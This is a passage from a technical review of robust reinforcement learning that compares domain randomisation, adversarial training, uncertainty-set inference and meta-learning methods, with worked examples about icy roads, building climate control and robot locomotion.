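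Their test of γ suggests that closeness matters a great deal. They expected a larger γ to improve performance in the base environment and worsen it in the extremes, but with ActiveRL, larger values improved performance in both. They suggest that when the penalty is weak, the generated weather is too unlike any of the test conditions to be useful.

This doesn't rule out a trade-off at higher values of γ. The main experiments with ActiveRL used γ = 0.5, the largest value in the tuning range. With a large enough γ, the method becomes ordinary training, which did worse in the base environment, so base performance should eventually fall as γ rises. A designer therefore can't rely on raising γ to improve base return, and has to find a good value by trial.

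The effect of the search's step size is harder to explain. Smaller steps worked better, but going below 0.001 made no difference. The optimiser moves each variable by roughly one step size at a time, so 91 steps of 0.001 shift it by only about 0.09 units. These shifts may add up over a training run, because the pseudocode starts each search where the previous one ended. If they didn't, the controller was trained in weather almost identical to the base environment's, and variety in that weather would be a poor explanation for its success.

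### Widening the range only while the policy succeeds

ActivePLR has fixed limits and a fixed penalty, so it can generate weather that is too difficult for the current policy. Several other methods begin with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), with a method they called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single environment, which they calibrated to match the real robot. The algorithm then repeats a simple test:

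1. Set one parameter, such as friction, to the upper or lower end of its current range, and draw the others at random from theirs.
2. Run the policy and record how well it does.
3. After enough runs at that end, widen the range there if average performance is above a high threshold, and narrow it if performance is below a low one.

The algorithm gives the base environment no special role after the start. If the ranges of ten parameters each double in width, a random draw has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of falling inside all ten old ranges. The policy could get worse in the base environment, and the algorithm would keep widening the ranges as long as performance at the edges was good.

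The researchers compared the method with fixed, hand-chosen ranges on a task where the robot hand turns a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. After equal training time, the policy trained on fixed ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the policy trained on expanding ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated test used ranges like the hand-chosen ones, so the policy trained on expanding ranges did about 5 percent worse in the other policy's training conditions and about five times as well on the real hand. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the gap is large. Gradually widening the ranges also led to much faster learning than training on wide ranges from the start.

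Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn this idea into a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise the entropy of the training distribution, subject to success rate ≥ α

DORAEMON uses entropy to measure how widely its distribution of training environments spreads. It estimates the policy's success rate under a slightly wider distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run. If the current success rate is too low, it moves to a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often.

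The constraint permits low returns in the base environment. In the simulated benchmarks, an episode counts as a success if its return exceeds a threshold of roughly 80 percent of what a policy trained only in the nominal environment achieves. With α set to 0.5, half of all training episodes can fall short, and these can include every episode in the base environment. In a test on a one-legged robot, the median return dropped about as far as the threshold allowed, while the range of environments grew. The threshold therefore controls a trade-off between the variety of environments and the return of a typical training episode, not the return in the base environment.

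Their hardest test was a robot arm pushing a box with an unknown centre of mass. The simulated results cover the full range of 17 parameters, and the real-world results come from 30 trials per method.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 15% | 13% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% |
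| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Policies trained on the full range from the start did worse than those trained with no variation, because they never learned to push the box, and even a cautious policy would have been an improvement. Tiboni and colleagues add that when a designer already knows something about the real dynamics, keeping the distribution near them as it grows may help, though this is a harder optimisation problem. ActivePLR's distance penalty is a simple attempt at the same thing.

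DORAEMON and automatic domain randomisation both vary each parameter independently. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li et al., 2025) introduces GoFlow, which uses a neural network to generate parameters together, so the distribution can include combinations such as heavy objects with high friction and leave out heavy objects with low friction. GoFlow rewards the network for variety and for the return the policy earns. It matched or beat the alternatives at solving a large share of the possible environments, but training was sometimes unstable. Rewarding high return also steers training away from conditions the policy handles badly. This avoids wasted effort on impossible environments, but it could also remove a severe heatwave that the controller could have learned to handle.

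*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) combines gradual widening with a measure of uncertainty like ActivePLR's. Several critics predict the return on data from the target environment. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the algorithm widens the training range by one step, for example by extending the range of a robot's extra load by 2 kg at each end. The designer needs data from the target environment, which is hard to get for a disaster that has not yet happened.

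### Checking for losses in earlier environments

A policy can succeed in a wider range of environment parameters and still lose performance where it started. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu et al., 2026) checks for this when training four-legged robots. It accepts a wider range only if the robot walks well in it and the new policy still performs well in the environment of the last accepted checkpoint, where its return may fall by at most 5 percent and its tracking error may rise by at most 5 percent. If the policy fails either check, the algorithm restores the old policy and tries a smaller expansion or a different parameter.

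Their records show why the second check is useful. The robot walked well enough in the wider range in 1,070 training phases, but in 414 of these (39 percent) it failed the check in the earlier environment, where its return had fallen to 78 percent of the old level on average. The automatic domain randomisation that OpenAI's researchers used could not have detected such losses.

Even this check does not guarantee a minimum base return, because its baseline resets with each accepted range and small losses can accumulate. In the worst case, ten expansions that each lost 5 percent would leave about 60 percent of the original return. A designer who cares about one particular environment could test every new policy in φ₀ and compare its return with the best achieved there so far.

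Bai and colleagues also found that training on more kinds of variation can make a policy less robust. They trained one policy on seven groups of physical parameters and another on only four of them, including motor strength and body mass. In a test that pushed all seven groups to extremes, the policy trained on four groups succeeded in 36.8 percent of episodes, compared with 28.1 percent for the policy trained on all seven. They attribute this to the extra groups using up training time that the robot needed for the hardest combinations.

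### Other building controllers

Some methods for training building controllers vary the weather without any search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) adds random noise to recorded temperature, humidity, wind and sunlight, which keeps the training weather close to the local climate. *ADAPT* (2026) relies on a learned model of how the building responds. Like ActivePLR, it improved on its baselines in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In familiar conditions, it used 7.3 percent less energy and caused 30.2 percent less discomfort than the strongest baseline. It was also more robust when moved between summer and winter or between Stockholm and Arizona.

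Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, measured a loss in the base environment. They vary 25 building parameters, such as insulation and heat-pump efficiency, instead of the weather. Their method, NOMAD-RL, builds on GoFlow. It favours buildings that the controller already handles well and that are still uncommon in training, and it penalises physically implausible ones. It also penalises buildings that a simple thermostat can't keep comfortable, which may exclude some of the difficult cases that a robust controller should practise.

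In the nominal building zone, NOMAD-RL's operating cost, which counts energy, discomfort and strain on the equipment, was 8.7 percent higher than that of a similar controller trained on that zone alone. In a zone with different properties, its cost was 51.4 percent lower than the specialised controller's. If the specialised controller's cost were the same in both zones, NOMAD-RL would have the lower average cost once more than about one zone in seven was of the second kind. Robustness could raise the cost in the nominal zone by more than 8.7 percent, because the specialised controller may not be the best possible one.

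The difference from the Arizona result may come from what each controller can observe. Jang and colleagues' controller receives the weather directly, while NOMAD-RL has to infer the building's properties from how the temperature responds. For this kind of problem, Chen and Hu (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that, under mild conditions, domain randomisation can produce a policy close to the best one for the real environment without any real data. They also stress the importance of memory. NOMAD-RL has a memory, so some of its extra performance loss may come from limited training. Boitel and Zhang call their training run preliminary and tested only one altered zone in this comparison.

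## Training against an adversary of limited strength

ActivePLR and the methods that widen the training range can vary only the parameters a designer has listed, such as humidity or friction. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) needed no such list in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* because they treated every difference between training and deployment as an extra force. For instance, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force on a robot's feet opposing its motion. They trained a second learner, the adversary, to push the robot in whatever way lowered its return most.

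### Training the policy and the adversary in turn

The method, known as RARL, alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to raise its return while the adversary pushes.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary, whose reward at each step is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy can overfit to one pattern of pushes. In the task with a one-legged hopping robot, the adversary learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air and to reduce friction by pushing against gravity while the foot was on the ground.

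The designer controls how cautious the policy becomes by limiting the force the adversary may use. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. Raising the limit has a similar effect to lowering α in CVaR, because more training episodes go badly. If the limit is too high, the robot can never do the task and has nothing to learn from. The designer also can't tell in advance from the force limit how much base return the policy will lose.

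Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. The table gives the return of the best policy in each set of 50 when nothing pushed the robot.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −1% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |

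Adversarial training lowered the return without disturbances by at most about 1 percent, and raised it on two robots. As with the building controller in Arizona weather, the gains mean that ordinary training had not found the best policy for the base environment. The adversarially trained policies also performed better with changed masses and friction, although the adversary had only applied forces.

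### Replacing some of the policy's actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) limits how often the adversary acts. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability p (α in the paper). Each p corresponds to a particular uncertainty set, so the designer chooses one number instead of describing the set.

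Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps along a cliff edge, for a return of 10, or by a safe detour, for a return of 6. A fall gives a return of −90. If the adversary interferes at each step with probability p = 0.1, the robot gets along the edge without interference 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time. The average return along the edge is then −17, so the robot takes the detour. It would choose the edge only if p were below about 1.4 percent. Keeping away from the edge helps here, unlike in the contamination model, because the adversary can use only the actions available in the current state.

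A second version blends the two actions at every step instead of choosing between them:

action taken = (1 − p) × policy's action + p × adversary's action

Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight. They tuned both versions on the hopping robot, testing it with body masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with p between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse outside that range. Blending showed no clear pattern. They then used p = 0.1 for both versions on the other robots.

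### The gain without disturbances

In most of the tasks, both versions beat DDPG, the standard algorithm they build on, even when nothing disturbed the robot. Tessler and colleagues suggest that robust training acts as "implicit regularization", meaning that it keeps the network from fitting its training experience too closely. A policy that has to work when its actions go slightly wrong can't rely on perfectly timed movements, so it may be better in general.

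The researchers tested this by letting the policy act alone during training while keeping the robust updates. If the updates caused the gain, it should have remained. It mostly did with blending, but with replacement the gain also required the adversary's interruptions. Replacement also beat the baseline when the researchers removed the random noise that learners normally add to try new actions, so the interruptions seem to have served the same purpose as that noise. Regularisation therefore plausibly explains the gain from blending, but at least part of the gain from replacement came from better exploration.

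The gain also depends on the task and the learner. On InvertedPendulum, replacement did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues think the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn to balance the pole, or that settings tuned on the hopper did not suit the task.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) retested both versions in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They compared them with TD3, an improved successor to DDPG, and found large losses. Their table reports the better of the two versions in each test. The attack columns below show results under their most damaging attack, which adds a bounded error to each action. OA-TD3 is their own method.

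| Robot | TD3, undisturbed | TD3, attacked | Action-robust, undisturbed | Action-robust, attacked | OA-TD3, undisturbed | OA-TD3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 719 | 705 | 56 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 740 | 2,616 | 1,070 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 621 | 2,865 | 806 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 2,941 | 1,461 | 676 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

Action-robust training lost between 9 and 87 percent of the undisturbed return. On Ant and HalfCheetah it also did worse under attack, so it gained no robustness there; the policies had failed to learn the task. The loss was smallest on Hopper, the robot on which Tessler and colleagues had tuned their settings, which suggests that better settings might have helped on the other robots. The 2019 gains may also be partly due to the use of DDPG, since a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement.

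OA-TD3 has no second learner. It trains an extra critic to predict the return if every later action is off by the worst amount δ, up to a limit ε:

target for the extra critic = r + γ × (minimum over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ))

The method then trains the policy to increase a weighted sum of the ordinary critic's prediction and this one, with 40 to 60 percent of the weight on the ordinary critic. When the two predictions lead to conflicting changes to the network, the method removes from each change the part that opposes the other. Without this step, the return on undisturbed Hopper was 3,073, slightly below TD3's.

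OA-TD3 raised the undisturbed return by 12 to 24 percent, but not all of that gain required an adversary. On HalfCheetah, adding random noise to the actions during training produced more than half of the gain, raising the return to 11,167. On the other three robots, random noise slightly lowered the undisturbed return.

### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

A fixed force limit doesn't depend on where the robot is. A shove that the robot can easily recover from in an open field may be fatal on a narrow bridge. If the only way to the goal is over the bridge, a strong adversary makes the task impossible, but an adversary weak enough for the bridge teaches the robot little in the field. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation.

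For each state and action, let N be the best return attainable without an attack and W the best return attainable against the strongest permitted attack. An attack is reward-preserving if some policy can still achieve

return under attack ≥ W + α × (N − W)

α is the share of the gap between N and W that must remain achievable. At α = 1 the adversary can do no damage, and at α = 0 it can use its full strength. Unlike a worst-case floor, this limit applies to the adversary during training and does not guarantee anything about the finished policy.

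On the icy road, driving fast has N = 10 and W = −90, so with α = 0.6 an attack may lower its return to −30. Driving slowly has N = 6 and W = 4, and its limit is 5.2. The right-hand side of the formula equals αN + (1 − α)W, which is Xu and Mannor's weighted score with α in place of λ. If attacks always use their full allowance, the policy will choose the safer action whenever

gain in W > α/(1 − α) × loss in N

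With α = 0.6, the factor is 1.5, and the car slows down. As with λ, it would drive fast only above about 0.96.

The designer still has to choose the strongest permitted attack, and a stronger one can make the policy less cautious. Suppose the adversary could also wreck a slow car, so that W is −90 at both speeds. The limits are then −30 for driving fast and −32.4 for driving slowly, so the car drives fast. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that if the strongest attack can destroy all the reward everywhere, the best policy under reward-preserving attacks is the best policy for the base environment. Training can still teach that policy to recover from disturbances, but won't lead it to take a safer route.

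A small grid world illustrates the method. An adversary alters the transition probabilities, and some squares end the episode with a reward of −1. The ordinary robust planner is so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the reward-preserving planner reaches the goal and still accounts for the uncertainty.

### Estimating how strong an attack may be

In larger problems, nobody knows N or W, so the method learns to predict them. At each step of training, it does the following:

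1. One critic predicts the return with no attack and with a constant attack at maximum strength. These predictions stand in for N and W and give the limit.
2. Another critic predicts the return for an attack of any given strength now, followed by reward-preserving attacks later. The program checks 40 strengths, each 25 percent weaker than the last, and finds the strongest one that respects the limit.
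3. The program draws the actual strength at random, with a 1 percent chance of exceeding that value.

Both critics make predictions for a copy of the policy that lags slightly behind the one being trained. The limit therefore depends on how much reward this copy can collect, which may be far less than the best policy could. If the critics' predictions are wrong for unfamiliar states, the attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to full strength, and full-strength attacks may cause the policy to lose the ability to do even the undisturbed task. To prevent this, the method keeps training the critics on new experience.

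The random draw makes most attacks much weaker than the limit allows. Attack strength follows an exponential distribution with a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so the average strength is only about 22 percent of the limit. The nominal α therefore overstates how much reward a typical attack removes. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the draw is conservative and suggest lowering α to compensate.

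### Constant, random and reward-preserving strength

Their neural network experiments cover one robot, HalfCheetah, and only corrupted observations. They leave attacks on the dynamics to future work, so the grid world is the only direct evidence about conditions such as ice. They started from a policy with 20 million steps of ordinary training and trained it for another 30 million under attack. They plot the returns as curves but don't list scores.

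With the policy frozen, lowering α strengthened the attacks and reduced returns, as intended. When the policy could learn, its return without disturbances stayed high at every α tested. Robustness was best at intermediate values. Under test attacks of strength 0.2, the best policies came from α between about 0.5 and 0.8, and both very low and very high values did worse. Lowering α therefore improves robustness only up to a point, because the policy learns less from attacks that are too strong.

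Training at a constant attack strength produced policies that specialised in that strength, and training at a large constant strength ruined performance without attacks. Drawing the strength at random from zero to the maximum gave policies that worked over a broader range. Reward-preserving training had the best overall balance, and with α = 0.6 it did consistently well across three kinds of attack. Specialised policies sometimes beat it slightly at particular strengths but did worse without attacks or under stronger ones. Schott and colleagues tuned three settings for their own method in this comparison and only the attack strength for the others, which may explain part of its lead.

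### Other ways to restrain the adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the adversary where the robot is vulnerable. The researchers found that under RARL a walking robot spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving, which taught it little about walking. In their method, RACER, the adversary loses reward when the robot shows signs of danger, such as a low torso. In one walking task, this produced much higher returns than strengthening the attack in dangerous states. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two critics that its learning algorithm uses.

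The table gives mean returns over five training runs. For RARL and RACER, Wu and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The ordinary policy, trained with a standard algorithm called SAC, faced no adversary.

| Task | SAC, undisturbed | RARL, attacked | RACER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 | 258 | 300 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 | 153 | 190 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 | 268 | 310 |
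| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | 499 |

RACER scored at least as well under attack as SAC did without one. But the runs varied a lot, and on Hopper-Stand RACER's standard deviation was as large as its mean. The new adversaries may also have been weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that when an attacker corrupts observations, the settings that do the most damage to one policy often fail against another. A policy tested against only a few attackers can therefore look more robust than it is.

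*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) restrains the adversary through its objective, which is the policy's total cost divided by the total squared size of the adversary's pushes. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, the resulting policy had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force tested, including one beyond the training range, and for eight of nine combinations of masses. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. The method has no trade-off setting, which saves the designer from tuning one, but the designer also can't use one to choose between base return and robustness.

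### Natural conditions do not react to the policy

The hopper's adversary reduced the robot's grip just as its foot touched the ground, but the slipperiness of real ice does not depend on when a robot steps on it. An adversary that sees what the policy does can therefore create dangers that would never occur naturally.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a shop ordering stock. Some robust models let the adversary set demand after seeing the order, so demand is low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a large order earns 10 if demand is high and loses 6 if it is low, while a small order loses 2 if demand is high and earns 2 if it is low. If the adversary sees the order, the shop's best option is to always order little, which loses 2. If demand can't depend on the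 order, the shop can guarantee an average profit of at least 0.4 by placing a large order on a randomly chosen fifth of days.

Natural conditions also tend to last. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) distinguishes an adversary that must keep the same unknown transition probabilities from one that can change them at every visit to a state. A policy's worst-case return is never higher against the changing adversary. The two worst-case returns are equal for a policy that ignores its history, but a policy with memory can do better when the probabilities stay the same. For example, a driving policy can learn from an early skid that the rest of the road may be slippery. If the adversary can change the probabilities, the skid doesn't reveal later conditions, so training rewards being careful from the start.

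Adversarial training can also leave a policy underprepared for lasting conditions. When the adversary replaces each action with probability 0.1, the chance that it controls five particular steps in a row is 1 in 100,000. A policy trained this way practises recovering from isolated disturbances but almost never experiences a long loss of grip like that caused by black ice.

Schott and colleagues describe two ways to make the disturbances more natural. One is to choose the environment parameters once per episode. This suits lasting conditions such as a heatwave or an icy road, but may miss weaknesses that only a well-timed disturbance would expose. The other is to let the adversary change a parameter during the episode but limit how fast it changes. Friction can then fall gradually over a stretch of road, but can't vanish under one wheel just as the driver brakes.

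## Policies that infer the condition and adjust

When a condition lasts, a policy can use its early observations to work out which environment it is in. A perfect ice sensor would remove the trade-off on the icy road, but real sensors make mistakes. Suppose that one catches 90 percent of ice and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of dry trips, and that the car drives slowly only after an alarm:

dry: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8

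ice: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−90) = −5.4

A car without a sensor can also average −5.4 on ice by driving fast on a random 10 percent of trips, but it then averages only 6.4 on dry roads.

| Policy | Return, dry | Return on ice | Average with 1% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −90 | 9.0 |
| Fast on a random 10% of trips | 6.4 | −5.4 | 6.28 |
| Slow after an alarm | 9.8 | −5.4 | 9.65 |
| Always slow | 6 | 4 | 5.98 |
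| Perfect sensor | 10 | 4 | 9.94 |

A designer who cares only about the worst case would still ignore this sensor and always drive slowly, because missing an icy road lowers the return by 94 points. But the sensor makes the trade-off much milder. Starting from the slow policy, each extra point of base return now lowers the return on ice by 2.5 points, compared with 23.5 without the sensor. Under Xu and Mannor's weighted score, following the sensor is best for any λ between about 0.71 and 0.998.

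If 1 percent of trips are icy, about 85 percent of the alarms are false. The policy should still slow down after an alarm, because the probability of ice is then about 15 percent, well above the 4.1 percent threshold. People may lose patience with so many false alarms. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts, while missed alarms can let a hazardous operation continue.

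### When the first sign comes too late

A car without a sensor can infer whether the road is icy from how the car handles. Suppose a drive covers ten stretches of road, either all dry or all icy. Driving fast earns 1 on each dry stretch and −9 on each icy one, while driving slowly earns 0.6 on each dry stretch and 0.4 on each icy one. A car that starts fast and slows down if it skids on the first stretch earns 10 on a dry road and −9 + 9 × 0.4 = −5.4 on an icy one. If the car can also detect ice at low speed, it can drive the first stretch slowly and speed up if the tyres grip. It then earns 9.6 on a dry road, only 0.4 less than if it always drove fast, and 4 on an icy road, the same as if it always drove slowly.

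None of this helps if the whole loss of 90 comes from a crash on the first bend and the ice can't be detected at low speed. The first sign of ice is then the skid that causes the crash, so the original choice between the two speeds remains.

*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a robot arm that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box fits only small pegs, and the farther one fits every size. After a few movements, the robot can learn how strongly its arm responds to commands, but it can't determine the peg's size within a single attempt. It should therefore adapt to the arm's strength and be cautious about the peg's size.

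### Narrowing the uncertainty set

Their method, SIRSA, starts each episode with an uncertainty set, described by a centre and a width for each unknown parameter. At every step:

1. Several neural networks each predict the parameters from the current set and the recent history.
2. The average prediction becomes the new centre, and the standard deviation of the predictions becomes the new width.
3. The policy chooses an action from the current state and the new set.

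During training, the critic receives each environment's true parameters, so it can predict how an action would turn out in any environment. The program draws environments from the current set, sorts them by predicted return and improves the policy on the worst fraction α. This optimizes CVaR over the conditions that the robot has not yet ruled out.

The table shows results for the peg task and for a simulated running robot whose torso mass, joint friction and rate of joint failure are unknown. Xie and colleagues tested on 20 new uncertainty sets, drew 50 environments from each, and reported the lowest and average returns. The average is not a base return, because no environment in the set is treated as the base environment.

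| Method | Running, lowest | Running, average | Peg, lowest | Peg, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, trained on the full range | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| EPOpt, told the initial set | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Identification without caution | 3,774 | 4,393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 4,872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Policy told the true parameters | 4,246 | 4,851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

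SIRSA did better than either robust training or identification alone. But telling EPOpt the initial set closed about four-fifths of the gap between EPOpt and SIRSA in lowest return on the running task, and two-thirds on the peg task. A building manager who can say in advance that the coming week will be hot and dry may therefore get much of the benefit without online inference.

SIRSA also did best when the researchers resampled the running robot's parameters every 50 steps, with an average return of 4,913 compared with 4,277 for a method that identifies the parameters but doesn't act cautiously. When the true environment lay outside the initial set, SIRSA's returns fell more gradually than those of the robust methods, which can't update the set.

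The method may underestimate uncertainty because each network learns by minimising squared error, which favours predicting the average of all the peg sizes that fit the history. With enough training data, the networks could all predict that average while the true size remained unknown, making the set too narrow. The policy also doesn't choose actions to gain information. Xie and colleagues tested parameters that the robot could identify within a single step or not at all, and left open the cases where it would have to perform a planned test.

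### Choosing a policy after each episode

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED, a method that trains a handful of different policies and learns from the returns which one to use, without inferring anything about the environment itself. It aims for a non-dominated set, meaning that replacing any policy with a random mixture of the others would lower the return against at least one attack. It trains each new policy together with an attacker, looking for an attack under which the new policy beats the best existing one by as much as possible.

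After training, the policies start with equal weights. Before each episode, the program draws one at random according to the weights, and afterwards it updates them:

weight ∝ exp(η × sum of (return / probability of drawing that policy))

The sum covers the episodes that used the policy, and η sets how fast the weights change. Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the program uses some policies.

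The experiments used five policies per robot and covered only corrupted observations. The table compares these policies with WocaR-PPO, which uses one fixed policy and was the strongest earlier method in most of the tests. "Attacked" means the lowest mean return across four kinds of attack.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, undisturbed | WocaR-PPO, attacked | PROTECTED, undisturbed | PROTECTED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
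| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED did better in every column, though the differences on Hopper are small compared with the variation between episodes. It needed up to 800 episodes to settle on the right policy. The theoretical guarantee is much looser. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the best of K policies after T episodes is at most

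2H × √(K × log K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, this still allows a shortfall of 20 percent of the highest possible return. Reducing the shortfall to 1 percent would take about 320,000 episodes.

Choosing a policy between episodes works only if the condition lasts longer than an episode. If 1 percent of trips were icy at random, the car would settle on driving fast, because that policy has the best average, and would still score −90 on ice. A small set of policies may also be too limited. The paper proves that in some problems with two states and two actions, the set must contain at least 2ᴴ policies to come close to the best return against every attack. But in the robot tests, three policies were enough to improve on the earlier methods.

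### Meta-learning for the hardest tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one policy to adapt to new environments from experience, often over several episodes. Standard methods maximise the average return over environments, so the policy can adapt well to common conditions but badly to rare ones. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) maximises CVaR over environments instead.

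In the first test, an agent can reach its goal by a long path or over an open bridge, which rain makes slippery. The agent isn't told how hard it is raining, but it can infer this from what happens. VariBAD, an ordinary meta-learner, learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell into the abyss. An agent trained for the worst 1 percent of rain levels took the long path. It had four episodes to learn how hard it was raining, but it avoided the bridge, where it could have learned this.

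RoML makes difficult environments more common in training. After each batch, it finds the environments with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. It uses importance weights to estimate where the worst share α of the true distribution begins, so that the sampling doesn't shift too far towards extreme environments. The policy then trains on every episode in the batch. A simpler version, which kept the natural distribution and trained only on the worst 5 percent of environments in each batch, failed to learn in every HalfCheetah test.

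Averaging over environments also removes a restriction on using a critic. When CVaR covers single episodes, a policy update changes how likely each bad episode is, which limits how an algorithm can use a critic without biasing its updates. A policy can't change how often each environment, such as rainy weather, occurs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that any standard critic therefore leaves the updates unbiased.

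The table compares VariBAD with a version that adds RoML. The worst share is the 5 percent of environments with the lowest returns.

| Robot and what varies | VariBAD, average | VariBAD, worst 5% | RoML, average | RoML, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | 1,558 | 1,072 | 1,581 | 1,259 |
| HalfCheetah, target speed | −82 | −202 | −95 | −184 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,645 | 1,283 | 1,580 | 1,378 |
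| Ant, target location | −229 | −500 | −224 | −454 |

RoML raised the return in the worst 5 percent in all 18 comparisons and the average return in five. The gain in the worst 5 percent was sometimes small compared with the loss in the average. On HalfCheetah with varying mass, head size and damping, adding RoML to another meta-learner, PEARL, lowered the average by 13 percent and raised the worst 5 percent by only 1 percent. These averages are again a proxy for base return, since the tables don't give separate results for the robot's normal mass.

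### Caution in unfamiliar situations

The methods so far adapt to conditions that resemble those seen in training. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studies what an agent should do when it sees something new. In the first task, the agent can either name a handwritten digit, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training on digits, it sees clothing and letters.

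The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar digits and for the value of help, but they vary for what each guess would earn on a picture of a boot. The algorithm repeatedly draws 20 of the networks and improves the policy on the one that predicts the lowest return.

The resulting policy asked for help on 89 percent of clothing images and 68 percent of letters. Most of the letters it tried to name looked like digits, such as o and s. It also asked for help on 2 percent of familiar digits, which lowers its score by at most 0.015 points per image on average. A policy based on a single network asked for help on less than 2 percent of clothing images.

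The robust policy's caution depended on the amount of training data. With only 1 percent of the training images, the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gives a steady reward, and the robust policy was no more cautious than the others. Its caution also depended on judging each image separately. When the algorithm planned for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29 percent of them.

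In a small driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road afterward. The robust policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles than the other policies, which almost always drove at full speed. The robust policies slowed down even though nobody had specified that doing so was safe. But the method covers only uncertainty about rewards and assumes that the agent has an accurate model of how the car will move, so it would not handle an icy road.

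Newer robots can also request help, and some do it too often. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy learns when to consult a larger model. In one group of tasks, it called the larger model in 38 percent of episodes, although it would have succeeded about 96 percent of the time if it had continued alone from the first call. In another group, it called in 16 percent of episodes and would have succeeded alone only 62.5 percent of the time, so those calls were better justified. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses recorded data to train a robot to decide when to ask. In simulated and real exploration, this robot made more progress per alert than one with a threshold rule, and its operators had less work.

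### Adapting and falling back on a real robot

Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, trained a four-legged robot to adapt in familiar conditions and become cautious in unfamiliar ones. A network summarises the last 16 steps, about a third of a second, as eight numbers that describe conditions such as friction and load. It makes several slightly different estimates, and their variance measures how uncertain it is. The policy receives

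w × average estimate + (1 − w) × robust code

The robust code is a fixed list of zeros. In training, the policy receives this code whenever an adversary may push the robot, so it learns to walk cautiously when given the code. The weight w is 1 when the variance is low and falls towards 0 once the variance passes the 90th percentile of its values in familiar conditions, reaching 0.01 at the 99th. About a tenth of familiar readings therefore trigger at least some unnecessary caution.

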